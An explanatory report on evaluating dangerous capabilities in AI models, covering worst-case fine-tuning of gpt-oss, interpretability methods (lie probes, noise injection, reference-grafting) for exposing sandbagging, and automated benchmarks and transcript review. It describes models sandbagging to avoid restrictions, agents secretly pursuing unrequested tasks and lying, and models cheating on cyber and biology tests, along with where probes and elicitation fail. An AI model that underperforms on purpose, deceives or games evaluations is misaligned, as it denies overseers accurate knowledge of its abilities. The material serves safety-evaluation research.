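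The researchers compared the trained model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The trained model scored one point higher than a helpful-only o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on all the others. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models to see whether it would give attackers anything new. On SecureBio's tests, the trained model scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, when both could browse. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The other models did not get the same training or tools, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

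For cyberattacks, the model trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line, security tools and a browser. To stop it looking up the answers, the researchers blocked every website they could find with solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test.

This training achieved very little. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so refusals had not been holding it back. Browsing didn't help much either. The trained model didn't use the browser in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised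 fine-tuning and having the model choose among several possible next actions, but neither added more than four percentage points.

They concluded from these results that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not substantially advance it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even after this training. The findings contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights.

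The study was a much better test of a downloadable model than measuring how often the released version refuses. But its conclusion is less secure in biology than the word "worst-case" suggests. The trained model performed about as well as o3, so the conclusion depends on o3 being well below High. A month earlier, OpenAI had begun treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

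The cyber result has a different weakness. When every model scores zero on the simulated networks, the test can't show whether training brought one of them closer to success. The faults that limited gpt-oss were also general, and developers have since reduced them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the same training would affect a stronger model.

METR (2025) reviewed the method as an outside party and made 17 recommendations. The review was limited because OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

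### When fine-tuning gives an upper bound

A model that still fails a task after training on it may be unable to do the task. According to Redwood Research, drawing that conclusion requires training tasks that resemble the test, a training signal that penalises underperformance, and a model that learns from the signal.

When there are few tasks, it is hard to ensure that the training tasks resemble the test tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If a model sandbags on only one of them, perhaps because it matters most to its plans, there is a 50% chance that the training set doesn't include that task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance, whereas demonstrations of other tasks didn't. A model may also recognise that somebody else wrote a demonstration, imitate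 it during training, and go back to underperforming when it writes its own answers. Evaluators can make this harder by mixing human text irregularly into the model's own, or by using reinforcement learning, where the model writes everything itself.

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a strong model perform worse, because it rewards the model for resembling the demonstrator, who may be weaker. If the model's own best strategy would succeed 80% of the time and the human demonstrations succeed 60% of the time, a perfect imitation scores 60%. This can happen even when people are better at the task overall, because a model may work best in an unusual way. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training them to work like people might have made them worse at the tasks.

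One remedy is better demonstrations, since a person can spend a week on an answer that a model would produce in five minutes. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards success by any route. But the grader must be able to tell the model's best work from slightly worse work, which becomes difficult once the model is better than the grader.

Fine-tuning also works only if the model learns from the training. Experts may be able to write only a handful of demonstrations, too few to change its behaviour. If the model underperforms on one training task in 1,000, fixing this would raise its average training score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training may not correct it. Some abilities may not respond to training at all. For example, a future model might be able to learn a skill over a month of work without any change to its weights, and evaluators may have no practical way to train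 it to show this ability.

Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can reward only what the model tries. A sandbagging model could avoid its best strategies, and researchers have trained laboratory models to resist reinforcement-learning elicitation. Redwood Research thinks evaluators can often deal with this by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model follows it. It regards deliberate interference with supervised training as speculative and likely to require very advanced abilities.

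Fine-tuning will probably work in many cases, because stopping sandbagging is a simple change, like stopping refusals, and models learn to stop refusing from very few examples. The results on password-locked models fit this view, although a lock that researchers added may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises by itself.

Evaluators can at least test their fine-tuning procedure by putting a password lock on a copy of the model they are assessing and measuring how much of the locked performance fine-tuning restores. If fine-tuning restored little of it, that would show the procedure is too weak to rely on. Full recovery would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show whether the original model has abilities beyond those the evaluator already knows how to elicit.

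### What it costs

The resources that fine-tuning requires depend mostly on the evaluator's aim. Reversing unlearning in a small model took 16 training steps. Imitating an attacker who has millions of dollars to spend can cost the evaluator millions too, and the evaluator may have to repeat the work for each area of risk.

An outside evaluator also needs white-box access or a controlled interface for training, and often gets neither. The work needs staff who know how to train models, because a badly run training job can produce the same result as a model that lacks the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, but found it difficult to get working and used simpler methods. Data may be harder to find than computing time. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have,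 and their cyber training set contained no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

A successful test leaves the evaluator with a model that doesn't refuse and may be better at a dangerous task than anything the public can use. This model needs at least as much protection from theft as the original weights, and if it can attack computers, the evaluator must also contain it while it runs. Publishing the method could help attackers repeat the training. OpenAI described its method only in outline and did not release the trained weights.

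## Interpretability: looking for abilities inside the model

After fine-tuning, evaluators still judge a model by its outputs, whereas interpretability methods work on its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Evaluators can read these numbers for signs that the model is hiding something, change them to bring out a hidden ability, or use them to estimate directly how capable the model is.

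| Use | What the evaluator does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for concealment | Trains a classifier to recognise lying or sandbagging from activations | High accuracy on staged lies and hidden goals |
| Releasing a hidden ability | Edits activations, or switches off parts of the model, and repeats the test | Nearly full recovery in many artificial sandbaggers, failure in some others |
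| Estimating ability directly | Predicts from the activations whether the model will succeed | Moderate accuracy on ordinary questions, mostly in mathematics and programming |

Direct estimation is the least developed of these. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list "internal capability assessment" as a separate category, but judge that practically all useful safety assessments are still behavioural, because researchers don't understand model internals well enough.

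A language model processes text through a stack of layers, about 30 in a model with seven or eight billion parameters. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They often find that a property, such as whether a statement is true, corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the stronger the property.

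### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one that detects lying, an evaluator would take these steps.

1. Collect examples and label each one as a lie or as honest.
2. Run the model on every example and record the activation *h* at one layer and one token, often the last.
3. Find a list of weights *w*, one for each number in *h*, and an offset *b*, so that *p* = σ(*w*ᵀ*h* + *b*) is close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the honest examples. Here *w*ᵀ*h* means multiplying each number in *h* by its weight and adding up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability.
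4. Test the probe on examples it has not seen, preferably of a different kind.

If the activation had only two numbers, (2, −1), and the probe had weights (1.5, 0.5) and an offset of −1, the total would be 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5. The probe would then give an 82% probability of a lie.

The evaluator also needs controls. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred examples can find a pattern even in random labels. One control is to shuffle the labels and train again, which should bring accuracy on unseen examples down to chance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used this control for two probes that scored 95.8% and 75.0% where chance was 50%.

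Shuffling does not reveal whether a probe has learned the wrong property. If the lies in the training set are longer than the honest answers, the probe may measure length instead of dishonesty. The evaluator therefore needs a control set in which lies and honest answers match in length, subject and style.

Labelling is the hardest part, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it to be false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, addressed this by training on conversations that show whether the model is lying, such as one where it misreports the result of a tool it has just used. Their 163,016 transcripts have equal numbers of each label and are controlled for text length and number of messages. Another AI model checked the labels, and the researchers estimate that 0.74% are wrong.

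### What probes can detect

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second task their user had not requested. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 50%. On two sets of agent tasks, the best probes reached 98.7% and 98.0%, while the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The probes' advantage is small, but they take far less computation to run. The best probes were more complicated than linear probes because they combined activations from several layers and many tokens.

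In another experiment, two models with different hidden goals both denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. Because both gave the same denial, no monitor could detect the lie from the text alone. A probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in this setting, and Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute their success to more varied training data and a more powerful probe.

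Even at this accuracy, an evaluator would need to check the alarms if lies were rare. Among 10,000 answers containing 100 lies, the same rates would give 94 correct alarms and 297 false ones, so only about one alarm in four would be correct.

The probes detect statements that the model represents as false, so they cover only some kinds of sandbagging. They apply when a model picks an answer it represents as wrong, but perhaps not when it writes a mediocre program, which may not involve such a statement. An evaluator might get around this by asking the model afterwards whether it did its best. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a similar technique, adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

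*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a sandbagging model trained to answer multiple-choice questions almost at random unless it sees a trigger. The model was hard to distinguish from a weak one by its outputs alone, but its activations on ordinary multiple-choice questions were highly unusual. The blinded exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* was a harder test of sandbagging detectors.

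### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property that the evaluator has labelled. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to list the properties in a model's activations without labels. It turns each activation *h* into a much longer list *f*, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Training reduces

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|,

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding it, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Ideally, each entry ends up representing something a person can recognise, such as text about viruses. Evaluators could then discover a property they hadn't thought to look for.

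In practice, the entries can be hard to use. Barez and colleagues list several common problems, including entries that never become active, duplicates, and entries that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

Le and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder with a much simpler method, which uses the difference between the average activations for honest answers and for sandbagged answers as the direction. They used both methods to restore performance that two models were hiding. The simple directions recovered 88% and 102% of the hidden performance, and the autoencoder 74% and 90%. (At 102%, the model scored slightly higher than it did when honest.) Le and colleagues note that *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, also found that simple directions did better.

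A likely reason is that the simple method uses the labels, while the autoencoder has to account for everything in the activations, most of which has nothing to do with sandbagging. The comparison is therefore more relevant to evaluators who already know what they are looking for, and less relevant to finding an unexpected behaviour, for which they would have no labels.

### Adding noise to the weights

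A probe can flag sandbagging, but it doesn't show how capable the model is. To measure that, the evaluator has to stop the sandbagging and run the test again. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) proposed doing this by adding small random numbers to the model's weights. These changes should almost never make a model much better if it isn't sandbagging, but in a sandbagging model they might disrupt the underperformance before they damage the ability.

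The researchers raised the amount of noise in 100 small steps, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and divided the best score by the score without noise. This ratio was usually within a few per cent of 1 for honest models. For models instructed to do badly, it was significantly higher in all 17 combinations of model and test. It was also higher for two password-locked models.

The most interesting case was Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters. It was told to do its best, but it came across a note saying that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. It then got only 66.6% of 30 problems right, and its written reasoning said it was answering wrongly to stay within the limit. This behaviour is closer to sandbagging by choice than a password lock is. Two noisy versions of the model got all 30 right and did not mention the note. But the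 noise may just have made the model less attentive to its surroundings, in which case adding noise would help only when the reason to sandbag is in the prompt.

Later results fit that explanation. In August 2026, Le and colleagues tried noise injection on eleven password-locked models and recovered 0% to 3% of the hidden performance. In November, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reported that noise raised scores on a general-knowledge test by 9 to 29 percentage points in three of four models prompted to sandbag. With noise added, two password-locked models scored about 16%.

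The 2024 gains on two password-locked models still conflict with the failure on eleven. Part of the difference may come from how the gains were measured. If noise raises a locked model's score from 4% to 20%, that is a fivefold increase, but if the model scores 84% with the password, the noise has recovered only 16 of the 80 missing points. The locks also differed, and the 2024 researchers kept the best of several hundred noisy runs. Noise is still worth trying because it takes little effort and a large rise in the score is informative, but no rise is very weak evidence that the model has no hidden abilities.

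### Reference-grafting

Le and colleagues introduced reference-grafting in August 2026. It changes one number at each of a few layers, whereas noise changes the whole model at random. *The Elicitation Game* had found that steering failed to recover hidden abilities, and Le and colleagues argue that it failed because of the kind of edit it used.

The method starts with about 40 questions that the model has processed twice, once in its honest state and once while sandbagging. For each layer, the evaluator averages the two sets of activations, subtracts the sandbagging average from the honest one, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction *v*. The evaluator then repeats the test with the model in its sandbagging state and applies this edit at every token:

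*h* → *h* − (*h*ᵀ*v*)*v* + *t*\**v*.

The term *h*ᵀ*v* is the activation's coordinate along *v*, which measures how far the activation lies in the honest direction. Subtracting (*h*ᵀ*v*)*v* removes the activation's component along *v*, and adding *t*\**v* sets the coordinate to *t*\*, its average in the honest state. Everything else in the activation stays the same. If an activation had only two numbers and *v* pointed along the second, a graft with *t*\* = 68 would turn (3, −28) into (3, 68).

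Those two coordinates come from a password-locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its coordinate was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked, a distance of 96. As the researchers moved the coordinate from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply around 61% of the way, and then levelled off. The steep rise was therefore near −28 + 0.61 × 96, or about +31.

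| Coordinate | Distance from locked to unlocked | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −28 | 0% | The model sandbags |
| 0 | 29% | Below the switch-over, so most of the ability stays hidden |
| +31 | 61% | Accuracy is rising steeply |
| +68 | 100% | The model performs as it does with the password |

This explains why more familiar edits can fail. Researchers often try to turn off a behaviour by setting its coordinate to 0, but here 0 is on the locked side. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount, and adding 40 would bring the coordinate only to +12. Setting it to +68 works from any starting point.

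Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance across the eleven password-locked models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the average percentages for six of the models.

| Model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting the coordinate to 0 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 102 | 34 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99 | 103 | 90 | 3 |
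| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 92 | 68 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98 | 90 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 101 | 0 |

Setting the coordinate to 0 worked well when the honest value was close to 0, but an evaluator can't assume it will be. Grafting along a random direction recovered nothing. Grafting did not harm the models when they were already honest.

Grafting performs roughly as well as fine-tuning and is much less likely to teach the model something new. A graft inserts the same few numbers for every question, so it can't supply the answers.

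These results are for multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, grafting recovered between 92% and 105% in three models built for code. In a general-purpose model, it recovered only 39% and made the model worse at programming when the password was present.

### Choosing the layer

The evaluator also has to choose which layers to edit. Le and colleagues selected up to five, one at a time, each time picking the layer that brought the sandbagging model's answer probabilities closest to the honest model's. On Llama-3-8B, editing the five chosen layers recovered all of the suppressed performance, while editing five random layers recovered 74%. Editing all of the roughly 23 candidate layers recovered only 45%, probably because so many edits disrupted the rest of the computation.

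A companion study, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), proposes a reason why the layer matters. It suggests that early layers write an intention to sandbag onto the direction *v*, and that a later layer reads it and determines the answer. Erasing the intention too early fails because another layer can write it again, and erasing it after the model has chosen a wrong answer makes no difference.

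In one locked Llama-3-8B model, the writing of the intention peaked at layer 15, and the model started to settle on an answer near layer 22. A single graft worked at any layer from 11 to 19. Across 33 training runs and prompted models, a graft at one layer restored at least 70% of the hidden performance in 28 cases, with a median of 96%. In one of the other five, layers were still writing the intention after the model had started to settle on its answer. A single graft recovered 44% of the hidden performance in that case, and grafts at five layers recovered 76%.

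### What a graft needs and where it fails

A graft needs paired examples of the same model answering honestly and sandbagging. Two pairs recovered 97% of the hidden performance, and five recovered all of it. But evaluators who suspect a real model of sandbagging may have no honest examples. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without the password, recovery fell to about 28%.

An evaluator might be able to collect the example pairs on a harmless topic, because a direction fitted on school science questions also released hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. However, the researchers had trained these models to sandbag on both subjects. A model that underperforms only on dangerous questions would give no sandbagged answers in school science to compare with its honest ones. A direction from one locked model recovered only 48% to 76% when used on another that the researchers had trained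 separately.

The examples do have to come from the same kind of sandbagging, because sandbagging caused by a prompt, by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning uses nearly unrelated directions. A direction from prompted sandbagging recovered about 0% in fine-tuned models. This rules out the shortcut of telling a suspect model to sandbag, finding the direction, and using it to undo any sandbagging the model was already doing. The same limit applies to detection. The coordinate *h*ᵀ*v* identified sandbagging on a new subject with an AUROC of about 100% within one kind of sandbagging, but the average between kinds was 42%, which is worse than guessing.

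Grafting also fails on circuit-broken models. It recovered −11%, meaning the models did slightly worse than before. A graft can correct the activations at one layer, but the extra training makes later layers disrupt them again. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

Results on circuit-broken models also depend on how the evaluator reads the answer. In a test on a model that another team had released, grafting appeared to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model rated most likely. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the true figure was 35%. Evaluators who use a graft should therefore check that the model can still write coherently.

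Tan and colleagues completely unlocked circuit-broken models by storing what the model computes while it reads the password and inserting this into later runs. But they also prove that this has the same result as typing the password into the prompt, so the method is of little use to somebody who doesn't know the password. More usefully, they found that a wrong password in the same format worked just as well, so an evaluator may not need to guess a secret trigger exactly.

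### Attention heads

Another approach is to find the parts of the model that behave differently when it sandbags. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) compares how the heads work together when the model sandbags and when it does not.

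The researchers asked four models 400 questions under two prompts, one asking for correct answers and the other encouraging wrong ones. For every pair of attention heads, they measured how closely the outputs varied together across questions, and they linked the top 25% of pairs. They then grouped heads that were closely linked under the honest prompt. In all four models, and with all four ways of forming groups, heads had fewer links within their own group when the model was sandbagging. The drop was small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points, but rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24.

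Next, the researchers switched off the heads that had lost the most links by setting their output to zero at the last token of the prompt. In all 16 combinations, this recovered more performance than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. It lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

The gains were larger when a small adjustment to those heads was trained on correct answers and the rest of the model was left unchanged. On the general-knowledge test, this raised Mistral-24B from about 24% to 71%, compared with 68% for full fine-tuning. Scores also varied less between repeated runs. On Qwen3-32B, their standard deviation was 1.3 points, compared with 19.3 for full fine-tuning.

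The adjustment also worked on models with sandbagging trained into their weights, and the researchers did not use the password to find the heads. With the adjustment, both password-locked models scored about 52%, compared with 28% and 18% after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have been at a disadvantage, because the study focused on small training sets, such as 4 or 16 examples, and Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. With five worked examples in the prompt instead, the locked models scored 58% and 51%, so it makes sense for an evaluator to try this simpler method first.

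The study does not claim that the loss of links causes sandbagging. The heads that lose links may only be a good guide to where an intervention will work.

### Artificial sandbaggers

The obvious objection to these results is that researchers built nearly all the sandbagging models themselves. A password lock gives the model two clearly separate states, so it is unsurprising that a single direction separates them. The researchers can also switch the model to its honest state whenever they like, which an evaluator with a suspect model can't do.

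Le and colleagues respond by testing models that learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning. They rewarded a model for wrong answers when the prompt announced that an evaluation was in progress, and for right answers otherwise. They varied the wording of the announcement during training and tested with wording the model had never seen. The model scored 85% without the announcement and 4% with it. Grafting recovered 99% of the difference between these scores, and 101% and 95% in two other models.

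The reply answers part of the objection by showing that a simple direction can arise even when nobody has trained the model on a password or shown it which wrong answers to give. But the researchers still chose when the model would sandbag and rewarded it for doing so. They could also get honest answers by removing the announcement. A model that had worked out for itself that a high score would lead to restrictions might respond to many subtle signs of a test, so removing one sentence might not make it answer honestly.

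When the researchers trained models to sandbag when writing freely instead of answering multiple-choice questions, grafting failed to restore fluent, correct answers in three out of four cases. Most dangerous tasks need long answers, so this failure matters more than the multiple-choice success. Le and colleagues say that nobody has tested grafting on sandbagging that arises naturally.

Evaluators might find a usable switch if they could make a model treat a test as normal use, and other researchers have steered models towards acting this way. Without this or another source of honest examples, a graft that recovers nothing doesn't show that the model has no hidden abilities.

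### Estimating ability directly

After releasing a hidden ability, evaluators still need a behavioural test to detect it. A more ambitious idea is to use the model's activations to infer what it could do, without having it perform the task. The closest existing work predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) had models answer mathematics and programming questions several times and recorded how often they succeeded. They trained linear probes to predict success from the activations just before the model started its answer. As a control, they made the same prediction from the words in the question alone. The table shows the mathematics results for GPT-OSS-20B at three settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

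| Amount of reasoning | Questions the model got right | AUROC of the probe | AUROC from the question's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 78% | 68% |
| Medium | 91.4% | 70% | 63% |
| High | 92.0% | 64% | 58% |

The activations contain some information about success that the question's words don't, but the advantage is modest. The linear probe also gets worse as the model reasons for longer and becomes more capable. A more complex probe reached 76% at the highest setting, so the activations still contain some information that a linear probe can't use. More of the outcome may also depend on what happens during the reasoning, after the probe has been applied. This decline is a serious problem for dangerous-capability evaluations, where a task may take hours and hundreds of actions.

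The probes were also better at predicting how hard a question is for people (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than how often the model would get it right (0.40 to 0.64). An evaluator could mistake a probe's estimate of human difficulty for a measure of the model's ability.

Reading the activations slightly later, at the first token of the answer, doesn't solve the problem. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy in predicting from these activations whether the answer is correct. How good that is depends on how often the model is right. If it answers three-quarters of the questions correctly, always predicting success would be just as accurate.

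These probes are also limited because they learn from behaviour. Their labels record whether the model succeeded, so if it was sandbagging when the researchers collected the labels, the probe will learn to predict the sandbagged score. If the model has never succeeded at a task, the probe has no successes to learn from.

Some work suggests that activations can reveal more than a model's answers. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) summarises research by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that models often encode more correct facts than they express. A model could rank the right answer highest internally and still consistently fail to give it. This comes closest to finding an ability that a behavioural test had missed, but it concerns single facts, and knowing the facts involved in a cyberattack is very different from being able to carry one out.

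For now, an evaluator could use such a probe to choose which failures to investigate, namely those where it predicted success. The evaluator would have to train the probe on tasks where the model has no reason to hold back, then show that it still works on dangerous tasks. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the predictions were good enough for a much less demanding use, helping to decide which of several models should answer a question.

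## Automated testing: benchmarks, model graders and tests written by models

Many of the tests described so far use software, if only to mark the answers. Evaluators can automate four parts of the work, and each needs its own check.

| Part of the work | What the software does | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Running a benchmark | Gives each model the same tasks and records the scores | Keep some tasks private and compare scores on them with scores on the public ones |
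| Grading | Has a second model mark written answers | Have experts mark a sample of the same answers |
| Reading transcripts | Has models search the records for cheating and broken tools | Have people read the flagged runs and a random sample of the others |
| Writing tests | Has a model propose tasks or attacks, or try to draw out an ability | Have people confirm that the tasks are solvable and relevant to the threat |

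### Running a fixed benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on running benchmarks automatically. CAISI's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the work into choosing a benchmark to fit the objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Nine countries and the European Union built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. An evaluator following the two documents would work roughly as follows.

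1. Write down why the test is needed and exactly which ability it should measure.
2. Choose a benchmark and read some of its tasks by hand, checking their difficulty, how the scoring works and whether the answers are public.
3. Fix the prompts, settings, number of attempts and scoring rules.
4. Do a trial run, repair any faults and record each change.
5. Run the full test, keep the transcripts and report the score with its uncertainty.

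When comparing models, evaluators should always score them the same way. According to the International Network, evaluators can use different prompts if the aim is to bring out each model's best performance.

Private (held-out) tasks help show whether a model has already seen the answers. Suppose a test's designers write 500 tasks, publish 400 and keep a random 100 private. If a model gets 80% of the public tasks right and 60% of the private ones, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ten, so the model has probably seen some of the public tasks in training. A gap of five points could easily be chance. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Private tasks can still leak during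 testing, because an evaluator who runs them on a company's servers has to trust the company not to train on them.

### Comparing models and triggering slower tests

Once a benchmark works, it is easy to run on another model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks by December 2026. Gray Swan keeps the test items private and runs new models on them as they come out. One benchmark measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with biological weapons. In a comparison of 54 models, the rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

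These figures measure safeguards, not capability. GPT-6.2 Astra has a low rate on the tracker, but with its biological filters off, it far outscored experts on virology troubleshooting. Most of the tracker's main results measure either safeguards or behaviour such as cheating on ordinary tasks.

When many models are compared, the top scorer is also likely to have been lucky. If 50 equally able models each answered 200 questions, with a 50% chance of getting each one right, the best would be expected to score about 58%, and its lead over the average would be due entirely to chance. NIST has tried a statistical method that handles such uncertainty more carefully on results from 22 models and three benchmarks, and reports that it is in many cases more precise than current techniques.

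Developers can also run a benchmark on every checkpoint during training. This could catch a jump in ability before the model is finished, and it gives developers more time to prepare slower tests, such as a laboratory trial or a simulated network. It is sensible to set the score that triggers a slower test well below the dangerous level, since an unnecessary follow-up usually does much less harm than a missed danger.

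Frequent testing produces more false alarms. If each checkpoint has a 5% chance of crossing the trigger by chance alone, the probability of at least one false alarm in 20 checkpoints is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the errors are independent. The developer can repeat the quick test with fresh tasks before starting the slow one.

Screening works only for abilities that the quick test covers. The International Network warns that automation can push evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they set out to measure. In biology, that favours written questions, so a developer that ran slower tests only after an automated test flagged a concern could miss a model that is unusually good at teaching laboratory skills.

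### Grading with another model

A program can easily mark a multiple-choice answer or check whether a model has retrieved a hidden flag. Marking a written plan takes judgement, and experts are slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore often give a second model the question, the answer and a rubric listing what a good answer must contain, and ask it for a score.

Carro and colleagues advise against using a grader from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to favour their own output. If the grader compares two answers, their order can also affect its choice. The evaluator can run each comparison in both orders to see whether the result changes.

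Experts should then mark a representative sample without seeing the grader's scores. The share of answers on which they agree with the grader can be misleading. Suppose the experts accept 20 of 200 plans. A grader that rejected all 200 would agree with them 90% of the time, although it had missed every good plan. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side accepts a plan. In this example both are 0.9, so κ is zero. Calculating κ between pairs of experts also helps. If the experts often disagree, the rubric is probably too vague for a grader to apply either.

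Even a fairly good grader can distort a score when success is rare. Suppose it accepts 80% of the plans that experts would accept and 10% of those they would reject. If 10% of a model's plans are good, the model will score 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17%. An evaluator who knows both acceptance rates can work backwards to the true 10%. But the rates may change with the next model, which might write more convincing bad plans, so experts need to grade a new sample of its plans.

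Some graders can check an attempt by running an experiment. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find known flaws in the parts of web browsers that run web pages' code. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grader could not accurately identify the cause of a crash, which limited the scores models could reach. OpenAI therefore added an agent that reviews the attempt and checks whether fixing the intended flaw stops the attack.

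A test can also reward a model for reproducing its grader's mistakes. In one of OpenAI's DNA-design tests, software called BPNet predicted how strongly a protein would bind to each design, and the test treated these predictions as correct. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because a better score might mean only that a model had learned to imitate BPNet's errors. The replacement tests use unpublished laboratory measurements.

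### Reading transcripts for faults

A score doesn't show how the model got it, so CAISI had models search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system.

Each reviewer model receives the transcript, the score and the intended solution. It also gets a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. For anything suspicious, it gives a reason, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. Three models review each transcript, and CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

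According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the team developed the rubric by starting with reviewer models that flagged too much, reading the flagged cases by hand and then narrowing the rules. Cases on which the models disagreed showed where a rule was unclear. Giving the models the intended solution also made them much more reliable, because they had been mistaking legitimate solutions for shortcuts.

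Hamin and Edelman, who reported the findings for CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, some models searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs, which led to a successful solution in 0.3% of transcripts. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, cheating led to a successful solution in 4.8% of transcripts. Models there crashed the target server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack, when the task was to exploit a particular flaw.

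These percentages are shares of all attempts, so they can understate the effect on a score. If 20% of a model's attempts succeeded and 4.8% succeeded by cheating, about a quarter of its successes would be invalid. The figures are also lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed some cases. An evaluator can estimate how many were missed by having people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If people read 300 and find no cheating, the true rate among unflagged attempts could still be about 1%.

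Transcripts can reveal faults in the test as well. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to find which of five candidates would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. OpenAI found that some versions of the model had worked out that only one would, because a label in the test software contained the words "single_true". OpenAI is retiring this test too.

After its review, CAISI took coding tests offline and limited internet access in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. It also rewrote its rules. An old instruction on CVE-Bench banned looking up further details of the flaw, which could have stopped a model from downloading the target's source code, as a human researcher normally would. The new instruction allows the source code but not published exploits. Such limits make cheating harder, but they can also lower the score of a model that doesn't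 cheat, as a sealed network can.

### Tests and elicitation by models

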